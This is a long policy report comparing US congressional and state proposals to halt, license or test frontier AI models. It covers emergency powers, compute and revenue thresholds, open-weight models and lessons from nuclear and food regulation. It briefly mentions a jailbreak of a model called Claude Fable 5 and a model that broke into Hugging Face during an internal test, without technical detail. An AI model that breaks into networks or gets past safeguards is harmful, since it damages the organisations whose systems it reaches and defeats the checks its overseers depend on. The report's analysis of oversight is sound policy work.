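In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Department block a release without asking a judge first. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

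The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published in outline on 19 November, also relies on an emergency power. It would apply when a model posed "a serious and immediate danger", according to Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Companies would face civil penalties for other violations. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different plan, in which NIST would lead model testing.

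In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This power might not be limited to emergencies. A developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have.

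The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models already in use. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) states that the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

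The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is closer to licensing. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. President Trump's executive order created only a voluntary process.

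Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill, proposes full licensing. Companies would need a federal charter and have to renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, would start with a testing programme. The text on Congress.wiki calls for a plan that uses the programme's results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. This would give Congress better evidence for deciding on licensing, but it would also delay the decision.

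Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December to increase oversight of the most advanced AI development, according to Targeted News Service. Three months earlier, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors inside all AI companies. These monitors could warn a regulator early, but someone else would need the power to act on the warning.

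The table compares the more detailed proposals as they stood in early December.

| Proposal | Tester | Who sets the standard | Power to stop a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private draft | The developer, with regular reviews by registered evaluators | The developer writes a safety plan; the bill sets the threshold for a halt | The Commerce Department, through a federal judge | Overrides some state laws |
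| FRONTIER Act, under revision | Independent organisations with a federal licence | The developer writes a plan for severe risks, as the bill requires | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary, in the July version | The revision keeps stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act, in outline | An outside body checks the developer's work | Federal requirements, including a safety framework | Emergency power for serious and immediate danger | Keeps stronger state laws |
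| Senate draft of September | In dispute | A general duty to design against catastrophic risks | The government could block a release, subject to challenge in court | Overrides state laws |
| American AI Security Act, introduced | The NSA | The Commerce Department | Release generally depends on the NSA's recommendations | No provision reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced | No testing role reported | The Department of Homeland Security | Shutdown order after an incident | No provision reported |

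None of these proposals had become law, and passing one would not put every rule into effect at once. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would give Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write its rules.

### One model under each proposal

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April. The model breaks into a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts when its safeguards are off. With the safeguards on, experts get past the filter in 1 of 20 attempts. Nobody has used the model to cause harm. Assume each proposal is already in force and covers the model.

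| Proposal | Who could stop the release | By when | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposal | Only the company | 1 April | The company decides after the evaluation |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Before 1 April, to prevent the release | Probably released |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Commerce Secretary | Before 1 April, to prevent the release | Probably released |
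| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal officials with the emergency power | Before 1 April, to prevent the release | Probably released |
| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | Before 1 April, to prevent the release | Depends on the meaning of "unsafe" |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | 31 March, or 30 April with an extension | The company fixes the filter first, unless the review is late |
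| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody before release | After a serious incident | Released, with a possible shutdown later |
| National AI Charter Act | A federal authority | No deadline reported | Off the market until the company shows it is safe |

The three emergency powers would probably not stop this model, because they apply to imminent, near-term or immediate dangers. A filter that fails one time in twenty is a serious weakness, but officials might struggle to show that a catastrophe would follow soon. Baker Botts points out that the leading developers' recent incident reports show no widespread deaths so far and no damage above $1 billion. An emergency power is useful if testers find an obvious and extreme danger, but much less useful in the more likely case of a capable model with a mediocre safeguard.

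The American AI Security Act handles this case better. The NSA could recommend a stronger filter, and the company would generally have to add it before releasing the model. If the NSA used its extension, it could delay the launch by 29 days. If the NSA had still not finished by 30 April, the company could release the model with the weak filter.

If a stronger filter counted as a substantial modification under the rule on modified versions, the company might have to wait for another review before using it. An exemption for changes that only strengthen a safeguard would prevent this delay, although the company would have to show that the change had no other effect.

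### Why a veto might be worth having

A halt works best before release because some harms are impossible to undo. Nobody can recall published weights, and by the time a company withdraws a hosted model, an attacker may already have used it to shut down a hospital.

Remedies after the fact are weaker, because a fine does not repair the damage. Crowell & Moring lists two bills before Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims sue developers or operators over hacking by AI agents. The bills would help victims recover money and give companies more reason to be careful, but they would not stop a release that a company wrongly believed was safe.

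Schiff has also argued that competition makes voluntary restraint hard to keep up, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A regulator's veto would matter most for a company with no leading model on the market, since it would probably lose more by waiting than OpenAI lost by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What mistakes would cost

A regulator with a veto can make two mistakes: it can release a dangerous model, or it can block a safe one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers submit 1,000 models over many years and 20 of them are dangerous. A good test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. The regulator therefore blocks

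20 × 0.9 = 18 dangerous models

980 × 0.1 = 98 safe models.

More than four-fifths of the blocked models are safe, even though the test is fairly accurate. The veto can still be worthwhile if the dangerous models would have done enough harm. It blocks 98 safe models for every 18 dangerous ones, so if blocking a safe model does society 1 unit of harm on average, each dangerous model would have to cause more than 98 ÷ 18, or about 5.4, units of harm to justify the veto.

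Now suppose the regulator has too few experts, so its test flags only half of the dangerous models and 30 per cent of the safe ones. It blocks 10 dangerous models and 294 safe ones. A veto can still be worthwhile, but only if the average harm from a dangerous model exceeds 29.4 units, much more than before. The example assumes that blocking a model prevents all the harm it would do. If an attacker can do the same damage with an older model, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5, the benefit is smaller.

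Delay has drawbacks even when the regulator eventually approves the model. UK AISI found that open-weight models trail the most advanced ones by four to six months. A 60-day review would use up between a third and a half of that lead if the developers of open-weight models did not have to wait too. Security teams would also wait longer for a useful tool. Developers could reduce the delay by starting the review while they finish their own tests, though officials would then have to check that the final version had not changed too much.

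### Who would use the power, and how well?

CAISI's small budget is a practical problem for any system that depends on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for compulsory assessment, argues that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment might be faster and more independent than creating an industry of private assessors.

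The American AI Security Act gives the reviews to the NSA instead of relying on CAISI. The NSA has long experience with cyberattacks, but would probably need other agencies' help to judge biological risks. Its reviews might also remain secret, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the agency was too strict or too lenient.

Political misuse is a more serious concern. A government could delay releases from a company that had criticised it and approve those from a company that supported it. The company might receive little explanation. When Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the concern. Jayapal's plan would involve politics more directly, because Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more.

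Officials might also refuse to use the power when they should. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. A Commerce Secretary who agreed with him would probably not declare an imminent catastrophic risk, however worrying the test results were.

Anthropic's draft guards against misuse of this power by involving a judge and by barring other federal agencies from suspending a model. But a judge would need time to hear both sides and might know little about AI, and the company could release the model in the meantime. As a compromise, an agency could order a short halt and publish its reasons, but would need a judge's approval to extend the halt. This would prevent a quick release without letting officials keep a model off the market indefinitely on weak evidence.

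These objections are stronger against requiring approval for every new model than against a narrow power to halt a release. If every model needed approval, a shortage of experts would delay all developers, including those with safe models. With a power to halt, the same shortage would mostly mean that officials missed some dangerous models, which is a serious failing but no worse than having no power at all.

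### Stopping a model before release

A power that applied only at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, but the bill has a similar gap. It covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would suit such a case better because it could stop development or internal use.

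Amodei's November proposals also cover these earlier stages. He wants developers to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. He also suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Some politicians consider this too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who along with Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as quoted by Common Dreams.

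Powers over internal work need more inspection than powers over release. A product launch is public, but a regulator may not know that a training run has begun. Enforcing a duty to wait 90 days would therefore depend on access to company records, or on staff and embedded evaluators who would report a breach.

### Federal power and state law

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which overrides stricter state rules. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply under a floor but not under a ceiling.

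The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. State rules on how people use AI would have remained. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that overriding so many state laws made it harmful on balance.

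The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would still have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. The revised version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for using AI to build new AI models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

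Industry wants a single national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The count covers state AI laws in general, only a few of which deal with frontier safety. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions.

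Other groups fear that Congress will replace strong state laws with weak federal ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other organisations that wrote to Senate leaders in September asked for a federal minimum that would leave states free to pass stricter laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

The dispute matters more if states gain powers to stop models. On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the state would also set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training and after release, and could limit the use of AI to design its successors.

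If California adopted the plan and federal law set only a floor, federal officials could clear a model and California could still shut it down. Companies would have to satisfy two authorities and would face a greater chance of a mistaken halt. But a dangerous model would not necessarily stay in use just because one administration refused to act. A federal law could reduce the conflict by requiring the two authorities to share test results and by setting a quick route to court when they disagreed.

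### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Democrats still need Republican support to pass most laws. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so they would need four Republicans. President Trump opposes further regulation and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. If everyone voted and every Democrat was in favour, that would require another 31 votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

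Some of the proposals have support from both parties. Obernolte, Maloy, Lawler and Moran are all Republicans, and more than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party group on AI safety. But Trahan may go ahead with her revised bill without Obernolte, and it could lose some Republican votes as a result.

Committee leaders also disagree over who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her plan, under which NIST would write standards and independent auditors would verify before release that developers meet them.

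Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act this session. He will join the House Democratic leadership in January and is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Sanders plans to bring back his superintelligence bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill would suspend advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements.

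California has fewer political obstacles. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses of its legislature, which returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on Newsom's recommendations. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode that urges listeners to support the plan, Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger threat to it than a vote in Congress.

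## Which companies and models should the rules cover?

A regulator with the power to stop releases can use it only on models that the law covers. Most existing laws and proposals base coverage on the computing power used in training, the size of the company, or both. These are easier to measure than the harm a model could do, but relying on them sometimes means including or excluding the wrong models.

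### Five ways to draw the line

Training compute is the total number of calculations, called floating-point operations, that a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb multiplies the model's parameters (its weights) by the tokens in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

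A developer can do this sum before training starts, so it knows early whether a law will apply. But compute is a rough guide to danger. Better training methods can produce the same skill with fewer operations. A model can also solve harder problems by using more computing while it answers, which training thresholds don't count. The World Internet Conference report lists this use of computing among the reasons for recent progress.

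Revenue thresholds exempt small firms, but they also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has sold little so far or gives its models away. A threshold for research spending would cover many such laboratories if the authorities can check their accounts, but it would not cover a developer that copied a leading model cheaply.

Measured capability is the criterion most closely tied to the risk a model poses. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute threshold, and the classified American test for a "covered" model measures only cyber skills. The drawback is that a developer may not know whether the law requires testing until it has tested the model.

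A law can also apply to a particular use, whatever the size of the company or model, as California's law on companion chatbots does. Such a law covers the deployer, who often knows the most about the users, but it does little to regulate a developer's internal tests or stop a criminal who runs a model privately.

### The thresholds

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria for designation, in Annex XIII of the AI Act, include the model's parameters, its training data and the kinds of input and output it handles. Lighter duties on documentation and copyright start at 10²³ operations, according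 to CSIS.

The American states set a higher threshold. California's S.B. 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model has some duties, such as publishing a short report on it, but a developer must have a safety framework only if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding this duty by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

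California's legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (S.B. 315) use the same two thresholds. In its June framework for legislation, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold than the states but combined it with a financial test. An earlier Anthropic proposal suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

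| Rule | Training compute | Size of company | How the line can change | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, safety duties | Over 10²⁵ | No minimum | The Commission can designate smaller models | A dangerous smaller model, until the Commission notices it |
| California's S.B. 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue for most duties | A state department recommends changes each year from 2027 | Efficient models; rich laboratories with little revenue |
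| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Same as California | A state office can recommend changes each year from 2028 | Same as California, plus academic research at the state's universities |
| Illinois's S.B. 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Same as California | A state agency can recommend changes each year from 2029 | Same as California |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | An agency reviews the criteria at least once a year | Any developer below both financial lines, however capable its model |

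### How many models cross the line?

Outsiders disagree about how many models the state laws cover. CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concluded from these estimates that S.B. 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the number of companies at five to eight, but also said that no current model had reached the threshold.

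If CSIS is right, California's main AI safety law, S.B. 53, did not cover Anthropic when its Mythos model alarmed the White House. CSIS could be wrong, because outsiders have to estimate how much computing power a company used. Under the law, the state is to consider in its yearly reviews whether people outside the company can verify that a definition applies.

A fixed compute threshold will also cover more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the frontier by then, and more efficient models with dangerous skills may stay below the threshold.

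Someone therefore needs the power to change the definition of a covered model. S. 2938, the Senate bill on a testing programme, would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring approval limits officials' discretion, but the process could take years. The EU's power to designate a model is faster but easier to misuse. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk.

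### Three developers under the rules

Consider three invented developers.

- An American giant trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, keeps the weights private and has revenue of $20 billion.
- A foreign laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights. It has revenue of $200 million and spends $600 million a year on research.
- A Californian firm with revenue of $10 million downloads the laboratory's model and trains it further, using 10²² operations, to find security flaws for clients. The extra training also removes most of the model's refusals of cyber requests.

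| Rule | Giant | Foreign laboratory | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full safety duties | Full safety duties, if it offers the model in the EU | At most, light transparency duties |
| California, New York and Illinois | Full duties | None | None |
| Anthropic's proposal | Full duties | None | None |
| A rule based on dangerous capability | Covered if the model meets the test | Covered if the model meets the test | Covered if the rule includes modified models |
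| California's companion chatbot law | Only if it runs such a chatbot | Only if it runs such a chatbot | Only if it runs such a chatbot |

The state laws do not cover the laboratory because its model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Being abroad would give it little protection, as Crowell & Moring reads these laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. If the laboratory had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, publishing the weights would have counted as deployment, which S.B. 53 defines as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. The laboratory still would not have needed a safety framework, because its revenue is only $200 million.

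Enforcing the rules against foreign laboratories would be harder than the wording suggests. An attorney general can sue a foreign laboratory but may struggle to collect a penalty if it has no American assets.

Other tests would give different results. Michigan's H.B. 4668, which CSIS describes as far from final approval, would cover a developer whose computing costs exceeded $5 million for one model and $100 million for all its models over 12 months. The bill would probably cover the laboratory. CSIS thinks its sponsors had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million, though the total cost of developing it seems to have been much higher.

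The small firm is harder to cover because it used one six-thousandth of the computing that went into the original model. California and New York look at how much computing the developer itself used, so the firm would probably stay outside their laws even if the original model had been above 10²⁶ operations. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuned models, but an analysis by the California State Assembly put it at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,000 times what this firm used.

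A firm can therefore remove a safeguard from a capable model without taking on any duty under the three state laws. That may be reasonable if the firm keeps the altered model private and screens its clients. It would be much less reasonable if the firm published the altered weights, but both cases fall on the same side of a compute threshold.

### Why open-weight models are the hard case

The same standard can affect open and closed models very differently. A rule that a filter must withstand ten hours of expert attack is demanding for a large company with a closed model, but a laboratory that publishes its model's weights cannot meet it, because users can run the model without the filter. Applying the rule to both would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model it covered. A ban may be right for the most dangerous models, but legislators should choose it deliberately.

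A better test for an open-weight model is to measure what it can do after a skilled attacker has removed its refusals and trained it further. If its capabilities remain below a dangerous level, the developer can publish the weights. Otherwise, the developer can offer the model through its own service, with filters and account monitoring, and perhaps publish the weights later, once defenders have had time to prepare. The test has to come before publication because nobody can recall published weights.

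Strict rules on publishing model weights have drawbacks, because open weights let firms like the one in the example, universities, and countries without a leading developer build on a model without depending on a large developer's prices or permission. Outside researchers can also study open models more closely. These benefits favour a narrow restriction based on measured capability over a general rule against open weights.

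A national rule would also have little effect on foreign publishers. Governments could put duties on domestic companies that host a foreign model or rent out the computers to run it. S.B. 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers, but CSIS found that the later state bills dropped duties on those operators. Such duties would make misuse harder for people who rent computers, but not for people who own enough computers to run the model themselves.

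The World Internet Conference's report proposes dividing responsibility according to how much control each party actually has over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. In the example, the laboratory would answer for testing before publication, and the small firm would answer for removing the refusals and for its choice of clients. The report's contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei, so Chinese developers may be open to some shared rules, although the report does not represent those companies' positions. Few governments seem ready to do this work, since fewer than 30 per cent of those the report assessed had fairly stable arrangements for overseeing data, supply chains and open-source AI.

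### How long would a rule for the giants last?

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the most advanced ones by roughly four to six months in cyber skills. If a leading firm releases a model with a new hacking skill on 1 January, under strict safeguards, an open-weight model with a similar skill might appear between May and July. Each new model would bring another such delay, so a rule that covers only the leading firms would still have some effect on the newest capabilities. The estimate does not cover biological skills, for which the lag could be longer or shorter.

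The lag may also change. Some developers train their models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic wants developers to monitor for unauthorised distillation and share what they find with the government and one another. If open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation, better security at the leading firms could lengthen the lag. New York's legislators considered a separate threshold for distilled models but removed it. CSIS notes that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models.

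Defenders with early access to a model can fix many software flaws within a few months, but Anthropic says stockpiles, disease surveillance and stronger infrastructure take years to build. Its framework therefore asks governments to invest in defences against biological and cyber attacks, regardless of where the capability comes from. Those investments would still help if a dangerous model came from a developer that fell outside every threshold.

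The giant would still have its duties under S.B. 53 if a similar open-weight model arrived. The law excludes risks from public information only if that information is available from a source other than a foundation model. The giant therefore could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that the laboratory's model gave the same one.

### What would compliance cost a smaller developer?

Smaller developers can object that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose lawyers, a safety framework and a yearly audit cost $5 million, whatever the company's size.

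| Developer | Revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Giant | $20 billion | 0.025% |
| Foreign laboratory | $200 million | 2.5% |
| Small firm | $10 million | 50% |

The expense would barely affect the large company but might force the small one to close. Cohere's charge of a cartel reflects a fear that large developers will favour rules their rivals cannot afford, and this example gives that fear some support. The $5 million figure is hypothetical, however, and published figures are of limited help. CCIA's estimate of the benefits of overriding state laws covers AI regulation in general, so it does not show what a frontier safety rule would cost firms of different sizes.

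Some costs rise with the amount of work a developer does. A company that does a tenth as much work as OpenAI would need roughly a tenth of the computing for monitoring. Legislators can therefore ask smaller developers for some safeguards, such as monitoring their agents, without imposing the same paperwork as on larger ones.

Revenue thresholds already remove most of the burden. Under the three state laws, neither the laboratory nor the small firm would pay anything, and New York charges only large developers for its oversight office. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that those companies' models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

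A threshold can also make compliance costs jump. California requires a frontier developer with revenue of $490 million to produce a short report on each model, while one with $510 million needs a full safety framework. Introducing the duties in stages would make the increase more gradual. Illinois does this to a small extent by giving a developer that newly qualifies as large at least 90 days before its audit duty begins.

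For dangerous capabilities, reducing the cost of testing is better than exempting small developers. Anthropic suggests funding independent evaluators with government money or a common fund. Either could pay for tests on a small developer's model before the developer published the weights. The developer would still face a delay and might have to change its plans. That is reasonable if the model might help someone build a biological weapon, because the harm would be just as great as if a large developer had made the model.

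## Has shared oversight worked in other industries?

Under most of the plans for AI, companies would design their own safeguards and someone else would check them. Food processors, nuclear power companies, chemical firms and aircraft makers have worked under similar arrangements for years, with very uneven results.

### Persuasion first, then penalties

The best-known theory of how a regulator can cooperate with companies without letting them exploit it comes from Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*. They propose an enforcement pyramid. The regulator first tries to persuade a firm to comply, and takes stronger steps only if the firm still refuses:

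1. a warning letter
2. a civil fine
3. a criminal prosecution
4. a temporary shutdown or suspension of the firm's licence
5. permanent loss of the licence.

Persuasion, at the wide base of the pyramid, should resolve most cases. If a firm resumes complying, the regulator returns to cooperation.

One reason for regulators to start with persuasion is that it takes fewer resources than prosecution. An agency that prosecutes every breach spends much of its time in court. Friendly inspectors also learn more. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, staff at nursing homes and coal mines often told inspectors about problems that head office had refused to pay to fix. But persuasion needs a credible threat of punishment behind it. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by an American wartime price controller that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75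 per cent would obey only if the 5 per cent faced a real risk of punishment.

For the pyramid to work, the regulator must respond to what each firm does and have a range of penalties, with a severe one at the top. A regulator with only a severe penalty may be too reluctant to use it. For example, a firm might save 1 unit by skipping a safeguard but lose 50 units if the regulator revoked its licence. If the regulator would revoke the licence only 1 per cent of the time, the firm would lose 0.5 units on average, so it skips the safeguard. If the regulator would instead impose a fine of 4 units half the time, the firm would lose 2 units on average, so it complies.

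The theory's logic is stronger than the evidence for it. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, as the theory predicts, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite lists later studies that he says support the approach, though some agencies have found gradual escalation hard to put into practice.

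The European Commission has a nearly full enforcement pyramid for AI, from requests for information to fines and the withdrawal of a model. The US federal government has voluntary agreements at the bottom and export controls near the top, with little in between. When the US government learned of the jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, it went almost directly to the top. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, an order to fix it by a deadline would have been more proportionate.

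### Plans that the company writes

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three types of rule. For a meat plant, a technology-based rule would specify which equipment to use, and a performance-based rule would limit the bacteria in its products. A management-based rule would require the plant to work out where contamination could happen and plan how to prevent it.

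American food regulators adopted the management-based approach for meat and poultry in 1996, partly because inspectors could not see or smell microbes. Each plant must identify the points where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor them, and correct any failure. It must also keep records for government inspectors, who can take their own samples. The plant does not need advance approval for its plan, but it breaks the law if the plan does not meet the government's requirements.

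This approach suits industries in which harm is hard to measure and firms differ widely or change quickly. Both conditions apply to AI, and the laws on safety frameworks in Europe and the American states are largely of this type. Coglianese and Lazer add that the regulator must be able to judge what firms are doing. If firms would gain from carrying out a good plan, requiring them to write one may be enough. Massachusetts did this with toxic chemicals, and about 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the reductions they had identified. If carrying out the plan would cost a firm more than it gained, the regulator usually has to check both the plan and what the firm does with it.

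A law that covers only the second stage can backfire. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm thinks a study has a 10 per cent chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to it, so the study is worth $100,000 on average. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of discovering a change that would benefit the public but cost the firm $2 million, and that the regulator would insist on it. The study is then worth

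0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

and the firm does better not to look. An AI law that made developers fix every weakness they found, without requiring them to test, would give them a similar reason to avoid testing.

Even a well-designed rule needs capable inspectors. A 2002 government review found that although every meat plant had an inspector, the inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' plans. California's S.B. 53 avoids this problem, but only because it allows weak frameworks.

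### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set operating standards and inspect one another's plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, kept its legal responsibility for safety. It licensed plants, could shut them down, and had at least one inspector at every operating plant.

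The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was responsible for inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how INPO also ranks plants from best to worst in a closed meeting of the companies' chief executives. A chief executive near the bottom has to face colleagues who know that another accident could ruin them all. Rees named *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared danger and judged the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

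By 1995, plants had almost 90 per cent fewer unplanned automatic shutdowns than in 1980, according to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). It is hard to know how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because all the operators belonged to it, which left no outsiders for comparison, and the government had also tightened its rules and enforcement after the accident.

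INPO could also turn to the NRC when peer pressure failed, so a company that ignored INPO risked action by the regulator. INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

The combined system still missed a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a group critical of the industry's safety record, reports that the NRC considered this the closest any American reactor had come to a meltdown since Three Mile Island. The plant had good official grades at the time, but the NRC later issued several adverse findings about problems that had existed while it was earning them, according to Union of Concerned Scientists (2017).

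In a 1989 letter to the NRC, INPO's president warned about relying too heavily on such measures. He argued that pressure to reduce figures such as unplanned shutdowns could encourage unsafe practices. For example, operators might hesitate to stop a reactor they ought to stop. AI developers could face the same temptation if regulators judged them by how few incidents they reported.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

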